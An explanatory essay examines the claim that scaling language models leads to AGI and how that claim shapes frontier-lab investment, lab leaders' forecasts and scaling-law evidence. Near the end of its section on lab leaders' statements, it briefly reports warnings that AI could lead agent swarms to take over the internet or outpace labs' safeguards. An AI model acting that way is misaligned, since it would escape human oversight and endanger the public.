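# The claim that scaling up chatbots leads directly to AGI, and its effect on investment

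## What the scaling claim says and why it needs so much money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The scaling claim is that systems like ChatGPT will become AGI if they get enough computing power, data and training, without any fundamentally new method. The heads of several AI companies have argued this since about 2019. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), have spent heavily based on this claim and have asked investors to fund the spending.

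Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether it is the reason people invest. Investors can commit billions because of a false claim, and a pension fund might buy the shares for reasons that have little to do with the claim, even if it is true.

### How a chatbot is made

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Such a network is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the network in short pieces called tokens. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative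 natural logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50%, about 0.11 for 90%, and zero for certainty. The model's prediction error is the average penalty on text that was not in the training data. Scaling at this stage means using more parameters, more text, or both. Compute (the amount of calculation, and by extension the chips and data centres that supply it) grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

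A pretrained model continues text, which does not yet make it an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Instruction training fixes this. People, and increasingly other models, write or rank sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to reply like the good samples. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a common view of this process, which is that pretraining on a mass of human writing leaves the model with many possible "personas" and the later training mostly selects among them. Instruction training takes little compute compared with pretraining. It grows through more and better examples.

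The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. This works best where a machine can check the answer, such as by running tests on code. Scaling this stage means using more tasks, more varied tasks and more attempts at each. Models trained this way also write long chains of reasoning before they reply, so labs can also scale inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. A lab pays for pretraining once per model, but longer reasoning raises the cost of every reply.

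Finally, engineers surround the model with software that lets it use a search engine, run code, access files, and work in a loop where it acts, receives the result and acts again. Such a system is called an agent, and scaling it means giving it longer tasks, letting it take more steps and running more copies together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that separating the core model from its tools and instructions will become less and less practical, so evaluators should test the whole system. The paper acknowledges that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it.

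The word "scaling" is therefore ambiguous. In the 2020 research that made it famous, it meant increasing the size of the network, the amount of text and the compute used for training. By 2026 it can mean an increase at any of these stages.

### What the labs mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 deal less with a future AGI and more with the present. But most people still quote the charter's definition.

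Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. In *Position*, they rank systems by how well they perform across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was one level below Competent. The researchers think Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier writers had in mind, while OpenAI's definition better fits Exceptional AGI, so a system could count as AGI by the earlier standard and still be two levels short of OpenAI's. They also judge systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, and think OpenAI's reference to economic value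 hints at deployment.

The later DeepMind paper changes the standard again. Burnell and colleagues split intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. That group is probably easier to match than "skilled adults", but a system has to do well on all ten faculties, so a serious weakness in any one shows.

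Amodei writes of "powerful AI", which he defines by a much higher standard. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It runs in millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models in form, but he allows for a different architecture, several interacting models or a different training method. His forecast could therefore come true even if the scaling claim, read narrowly, is false.

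Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly used a financial definition of AGI in their dealings, with a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan (2026) discuss this and other definitions in *Pathways to AGI*. They call the companies' definitions political instruments, because the wording steers attention towards some abilities and lends legitimacy to the company's existing business. Even if the companies didn't choose the wording for that purpose, "AGI in two years" is not a checkable forecast until the speaker says which definition they mean.

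### Five links

The claim that bigger training runs lead to AGI depends on at least five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

1. Prediction error falls predictably as compute grows. This concerns only the average penalty described above, and experiments can test it directly.
2. Lower error brings broader ability. A model could get better at guessing words without getting better at anything else that people care about. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats an objection he first made in 2022, that predicting words in a sentence is a long way from deep comprehension. Amodei holds that more compute and more training tasks make systems predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The last few words matter, since nobody can draw a curve for a skill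 that has no good test.
3. The trend lasts long enough to reach AGI. Marcus likens scaling laws to Moore's law, the long regular growth in the power of computer chips, which was an observation about an industry and arguably began to slow. Amodei grants that continuation "is not certain" and leans on a track record of about ten years.
4. Chips, power, data and money suffice. A curve can hold perfectly and still be useless if the next point on it costs more than anyone can pay.
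5. Nothing essential is missing. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after training has ended. If that needs a different design, extra compute could improve everything else and still stop short of AGI.

If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. This slightly understates the labs' chances, because when one input gives poorer returns they put the money into another, and a link that fails in one form may hold in another.

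### Three versions of the claim

How much the fifth link matters depends on which version of the claim is meant. In the strong version, larger chatbots, built by the same method with more parameters and more text, are enough to reach AGI. Marcus quotes Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022 that the game was over and that what remained was to make the models bigger, safer and more efficient. The middle version adds reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to the language model and scales all of it together, which is much closer to what the labs do.

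The weak version of the claim assumes less about today's methods, though its consequences would be at least as large. Current systems need not grow into AGI themselves, so long as they become good enough at AI research to help invent whatever is missing. Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and thinks the company may be only one to two years from a point where one generation of models builds the next on its own. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this loop as the core business plan in the company's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The weak version could hold even if current methods lack something AGI needs, but it adds the assumption that research is held back by a shortage of the kind of work models can do, rather than by, say, the compute for running experiments.

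People in this debate often defend one version of the claim and attack another. Marcus's 2025 article argued against the strong version. He treated extra reasoning time as a separate bet, which he doubted because the demonstrations came from mathematics and coding, where large amounts of checked data are easy to produce. His examples of basic errors in arithmetic and spelling are out of date. What reasoning models have since done in mathematics is a fair reply to his doubts about reasoning time, but it doesn't answer his argument against the strong version, because those models depended on a change of method. Amodei cites a decade of smooth progress, much of it from larger pretraining runs, to support a forecast that now relies on training tasks and AI-written code. The two men may disagree less than they seem to. Marcus ends by allowing that scaling may be part of the solution and that genuinely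 new ideas will probably be necessary. Someone who holds the weak version could agree, and expect machines to come up with some of those ideas.

### How a lab raises and spends money

A private lab gets most of its cash from equity rounds, in which it sells new shares at an agreed valuation. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which meant selling less than 1% of the company. At a tenth of that valuation, it would have to sell roughly ten times as large a share to raise the same amount. A high valuation is therefore a reward for scaling that also makes further scaling easier to fund.

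Some investors own data centres and can pay partly in cloud credits, which give the lab computing time on the investor's machines. The lab gets what it would have bought anyway, and the investor gains a large customer. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also supply its compute, buy its models and compete with it. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no votes. A cloud company can have good reasons to own such shares without having any view about AGI.

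Labs get most of their compute through long contracts, reserving capacity years ahead because chips, buildings and power take years to arrange. Forlini describes Anthropic agreements lasting from one year to twenty, with some capacity starting only between 2028 and 2031. Reporters' totals from the October 2026 filing ranged from $542 billion to about $750 billion, depending on what they included. The amended filing of November put purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that figure. The $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, though the payments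 are also spread over many years.

A lab pays to train a model before it can sell it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on the compute that served its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

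Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought about $5 billion of short-term compute. At this stage, investors' money mostly backs commitments for later years rather than covering running costs. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its committed spending.

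### Why the price depends on models that do not exist yet

An ordinary software firm writes a program, sells copies at little extra cost and collects subscriptions. Last year's program still works this year. An investor can roughly estimate the firm's value from its current customers and their renewal rate.

That method soon fails with a frontier lab. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, a little over 1% of the commitments in the November filing. It owes much of the money for compute regardless of how much its customers use.

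Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by less than 50% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's new one impressed them. He mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause, and one quarter is weak evidence. If he is right about the models, a disappointing generation slowed revenue growth within about three months.

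Suppose, using invented numbers, that present products account for 80 of every 100 dollars of a software firm's value and future products for 20. An investor who loses half their confidence in the future products will value the firm 10% lower. For a lab, the proportions seem closer to the reverse, so the same loss of confidence would lower its value by 40%. Fixed commitments make this worse, because the bills stay the same when revenue falls short.

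An investor can believe in future models without believing in AGI. Very good tools for coding, accounting and office work might bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An investor who expects that needs the first two links to hold, and the third to hold for a few more years, but does not need the fifth. Confidence in AGI also doesn't settle what a lab is worth. Marcus argued in 2025 that the labs all know much the same recipe, which was why they were in a price war. If that continues up to AGI and beyond, several companies could build AGI and most of the gains could go to their customers.

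## What lab leaders and their allies have said in public

Lab leaders have mostly argued for AGI on personal blogs and in long podcast interviews. Such statements are good evidence of what a person was willing to claim on a given date, but weaker evidence of what the person believed, because the audience includes potential investors, recruits, rivals and regulators.

### OpenAI's statements, 2018 to January 2025

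OpenAI's 2018 charter is more cautious than what came later. OpenAI wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain" and that it expected to need "substantial resources", but it didn't commit to a method or mention language models. It was clearer about its goal, using the term AGI 12 times by Index.vn's (2026) count. The company also promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Dario Amodei's 2026 forecasts for Anthropic come close to that wording, and the two companies still compete.

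The scaling claim caught on more widely after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern admitted to being as surprised as most people that such an increase had not run into diminishing returns. Gwern concluded that networks keep gaining new abilities as they absorb more data and compute, which is the scaling claim in its simplest form.

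In a September 2024 blog post called "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible "in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* notes that he allowed for a longer wait and explained the coming change by saying that "deep learning worked". Because he said only that superintelligence was "possible" in "a few" thousand days, and that it might take longer, nothing that happens before the late 2030s could show that he was wrong.

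His next statement was much firmer. In "Reflections", posted in January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the company was already turning towards superintelligence and had not foreseen that it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Two weeks later he asked fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. According to Fortune (2025), rumours that OpenAI had already reached AGI had spread after its employees posted teasers. Altman didn't contradict himself, because he had claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but readers had heard the stronger claim, partly because of the employees' posts.

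### Intelligence as a logarithm

Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* is the clearest economic argument from any lab leader. He begins by loosely defining AGI as a system that tackles complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which is easier to meet than the definition in OpenAI's charter. In a footnote, he says he isn't reinterpreting the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft.

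Altman then claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which are training compute, data and inference compute. Multiplying those resources by ten therefore always adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds no more than going from $100 million to $1 billion did. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are predictable and never stop. Taken alone, though, the relationship also implies steeply rising costs, and a sensible investor might see that as a reason to stop early.

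He answers that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of each step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". He concludes from the second claim that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Whether the investment pays off depends on the claim about value. Suppose each step multiplies the system's value by b and, as the logarithm requires, its cost by ten. Value per dollar then halves at every step if b is 5 and doubles if b is 20. Ordinary exponential growth in value is therefore enough only if b is above ten. Super-exponential growth means that b itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten and the investment pays off. If costs fall, b doesn't need to be as high. But Altman gives no data for the growth in value, only a thought experiment about a million junior software engineers working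 at once.

AI's value to society can also exceed the profit labs make from it. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. If the comparison holds, AI could be as valuable to society as he expects while the companies that make it remain ordinary investments.

In September 2025 Altman connected the argument more directly to money. In "Abundant Intelligence", he wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He promised to explain the financing later and said he had "some interesting new ideas", given that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue". This claim is simpler than the one about AGI because it requires only customers who will pay for more computing than OpenAI can supply.

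### Amodei, Hassabis and Musk

In his main optimistic essay, "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI, his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could come as early as 2026, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. In January 2025 he gave a timeline of two to three years. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. His earliest date therefore slipped by about a year between the two essays, but it hardly moved after January 2025.

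Dario Amodei gave probabilities in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought the odds were about even. By the time of the interview, he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about disasters, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories. The rest was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He expected one or two years for programming. The ten-year forecast is much easier to defend than the short one, and a listener who remembers only "one or two years" misses most of his hedging.

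Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious about the scaling claim. At an Axios event in December 2025, he argued that labs must push scaling as far as possible because scaled-up systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. However, he suspected that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs. His forecast for AGI nevertheless shortened from perhaps ten years in autumn 2024 to three to five years by January 2025. Google can pay for DeepMind out of its other businesses, so Hassabis has less need than Altman or Amodei to persuade outside investors. That may partly explain his caution, as may his long career in research.

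Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made some of the boldest predictions. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. That April he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years.

### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

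*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay, made the fullest public argument for AGI by a particular date, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Leopold Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on controlling superhuman AI, and had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time the essay began to circulate. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described the essay as speculative but a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other. That September, Aschenbrenner presented the argument at a seminar of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

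He counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He adds up how much three things improved in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, projects each forward four more years, and asks what a second increase of the same size would bring.

Aschenbrenner starts with compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. It put the overall increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times. The longer trend is roughly a tripling each year. This is the best-measured step in his argument, even though outsiders made the estimates. Aschenbrenner considered another hundredfold increase very likely by the end of 2027, which meant a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered a thousandfold increase plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. These predictions depend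 on what investors do, so they become more likely to come true if enough investors believe the argument.

Algorithmic efficiency, the next factor, means getting the same result from less compute. The best data are for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where efficiency also improved by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Leading labs had stopped publishing such details by then, so Aschenbrenner inferred the newest models' progress from prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far better, and OpenAI then priced GPT-4o at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's price. (Altman later said the price fell 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he may have been thinking of the much smaller GPT-4o mini.) Prices also reflect competition and cheaper ways of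 running models, so they are only a rough guide to training efficiency. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that efficiency would improve by another two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner's third source of progress is what he calls "unhobbling", removing obvious handicaps so that a model can use abilities it already has. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found that the same underlying GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks in its basic form, 20% with the training it had at release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and surrounding software. Aschenbrenner concedes that such gains are hard to express in the same units as compute. To turn chatbots into something like remote workers, he expected labs to give models the background a new employee picks up in the first few weeks, let them use a computer as a person does, and train them to think for much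 longer.

Longer thinking is the most interesting of these, because Aschenbrenner made the case for it before the public had seen it work on a large scale. He estimated that, at 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to several months. A study of the board game Hex had found that about 16 times more compute during play could replace ten times more compute in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking might be worth roughly 1,000 times more training compute. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that they may not, but he was still extrapolating to office work from a board game with clear rules and a definite winner.

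Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and efficiency together will add three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of five, a 100,000-fold increase. Unhobbling would add to that. The two long-run trends together give a factor of ten a year, so four years would bring a 10,000-fold increase. Reaching his best guess requires counting nearly five years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, or assuming that spending will grow faster than its trend. Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that because the factors multiply, errors in them multiply too. If compute and efficiency each grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the four-year increase would be about 250-fold.

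Aschenbrenner's argument depends on its last step, an extrapolation from earlier models. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasons that another increase of the same size should produce something like an expert. He says this takes only a belief in "straight lines on a graph". The graph's horizontal axis has units, but the school ages on the other axis are an analogy, which he himself calls imperfect. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a good student from a working scientist. He assumes that they are about as far apart as a preschooler and a high-school student.

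Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because labs could run short of training data. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, while a standard collection of web text contained about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates, and repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He guessed that labs would get past the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts. If they did, and AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, he thought hundreds of millions of copies might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

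### One prediction or several?

The leaders' explanation of how AI would reach AGI has changed since 2020. At first they pointed mostly to larger pretraining runs. By January 2025 Altman was writing that OpenAI had moved on to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", and a month later his formula for intelligence included the compute a model uses while answering. In June 2025, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that existing tools would help researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. By January 2026 Amodei was giving the use of AI to build better AI as one of his main reasons for expecting progress to speed up.

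Amodei sees all this as a prediction coming true. He told Patel that he wrote it down in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs: compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and engineering that keeps the calculations numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective, and earning rewards through reinforcement learning is another. He says reinforcement learning now behaves as pretraining did, with results improving in proportion to the logarithm of training time, in mathematics contests and on a wide range of other tasks. He also expects it to generalize in the same way. GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and GPT-2 did better because it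 was trained on text from across the web.

Aschenbrenner is in some ways a better witness for this view than Amodei, because he published first. In June 2024 he wrote in an essay that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their work and reason at length. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, so he did not make up this account afterwards. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have known what was coming, although he says the essay draws only on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip.

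The opposite view is that people have stretched the claim to fit events. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, argued this in a note on Amodei's January 2026 essay. Amodei acknowledges that progress can look uneven from month to month but calls the longer trend smooth. Lockwood sees this as the same kind of reinterpretation that kept Moore's law alive, where defenders can add a new source of improvement whenever an old one weakens and declare that the law still holds. Amodei's list of inputs is open to this objection because it could cover almost any success that uses a lot of computing. It is also hard for outsiders to test. Patel told Amodei that pretraining had well-known public trends, while reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law.

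Both sides can claim the results on MATH, a set of competition problems published in 2021. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced it, said that making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve the problems and that new algorithms would probably be needed. The best scores rose from about 5% to 50% by the middle of 2022, and had passed 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner counts this as an embarrassment for the sceptics. But the model that reached 50% answered each question 64 times and took a majority vote, and Aschenbrenner himself says step-by-step reasoning improves results on such problems as much as using more than ten times the compute. The paper was badly wrong about how long progress would take, but arguably right that larger models alone would not be enough.

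"One prediction" seems the fairer description for Amodei and Aschenbrenner, since both allowed for reinforcement learning before it became central. It doesn't fit the people who said that only bigger models were still needed. The difference matters less to an investor than it might seem, because in both accounts the labs found another source of gains when they needed one. That record is encouraging, but it reflects successful research, which is harder to extrapolate than a fitted curve.

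### Predictions that have come due

Few leaders have given both a date and a test that an outsider could apply. These are some of the better-known predictions whose dates have arrived.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human by 2025 | It did not happen in 2025. |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models overtake PhD-level experts on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, within a generation or two | OpenAI's o3 beat the experts' score in December 2024. |
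| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | It had not arrived by early December 2026. This was his earliest date, so it is not strictly a miss. |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Agents changed programming. The effect on companies' output was much harder to see. |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic by January 2026, but not of software in general. |
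| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights in 2026 | AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. |

The sample is small and not random, but its predictions about tests, code and mathematics did well, and one came true early. Musk's prediction about general intelligence failed, and Altman's about companies' output is still hard to judge.

Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true can depend on how it is worded. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Patel objected that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, since compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) already write all the lines of software. Amodei agreed. He said his prediction had come true "at least at some places", but people had misunderstood it as being about more than lines of code, which he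 called a very weak criterion. He said that writing 90% of the lines is far from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and even further from reducing demand for engineers by 90%, though he thought the industry was moving through these stages very fast. Patel answered that he had not yet seen a flood of new software. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it would have helped to make it in March 2025, when the headline was that AI would soon write nearly all code.

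The latest statements are more alarming than the earlier ones. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The following month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and told investors that its models already contribute to its research and might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Such a warning can be sincere and also help to sell shares, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful. Amodei's deadline falls between March and September 2027. Altman's forecast that robots may be doing tasks in the real world and Aschenbrenner's forecast of an AI that can do an AI researcher's job are also for 2027.

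## Scaling laws and what training experiments predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. Researchers train many small models, measure their errors, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the error of a larger model that nobody has trained yet. These curves are the best-measured evidence for the scaling claim, but they predict only how well a model guesses the next piece of text.

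### The 2020 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the results that made the idea famous. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who guided the project. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team then measured each model's prediction error, called its loss.

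The loss followed power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as there was plenty of data. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, although the team pointed out that they must flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero.

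The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. This was good news for anyone hoping to make progress through spending, because it suggested that, at least among transformers, size mattered much more than design.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. Their results implied that with ten times the compute, a lab should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The results favored larger models even though loss fell slightly faster with extra data than with extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because larger models learn more from each token. Labs followed the advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion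 tokens.

### Chinchilla

The 2020 advice on how to divide a training budget between model size and text turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on, for every run. Models measured partway through a long schedule performed worse than they would have in a short run with its own schedule. The team therefore underestimated how well a model could do on less text, which distorted their comparison of data with size.

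To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

They summarized their experiments in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

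L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is that from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

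For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The model-size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.937. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a lab with ten times the compute would multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The predicted loss would then fall to 1.865, or to 1.814 with a hundred times the compute.

The first tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051, and a third would lower it by 0.036. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by about 30% less, and the loss stays above 1.69 however much compute is used. The whole hundredfold increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) from 14.4% to 16.3%.

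A better balance between parameters and training text can also lower the loss. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, which is 0.057 higher than Chinchilla's because Chinchilla balanced the two better. That difference is about four-fifths of the reduction that ten times more compute would have produced.

### How far to trust the curve

The constants the DeepMind team published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. They found that the team's fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding one exponent had added another error. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

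| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.817 |

Under the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase lowers the predicted loss by 0.088 instead of 0.123. The original formula predicted a loss of 1.814 after that increase, slightly below the corrected floor, which no model should be able to reach. The floor has a standard error of about 0.03, so the two formulas don't strictly contradict each other, but they give quite different forecasts from nearly the same data.

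The practical advice held up better than the constants. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that three ways of counting the models' parameters differed by up to 15.2%, but all gave a ratio of about 20. Labs often deliberately train a smaller model on more data than this ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In one example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for customers. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data would give the same quality and cut total compute by 28%.

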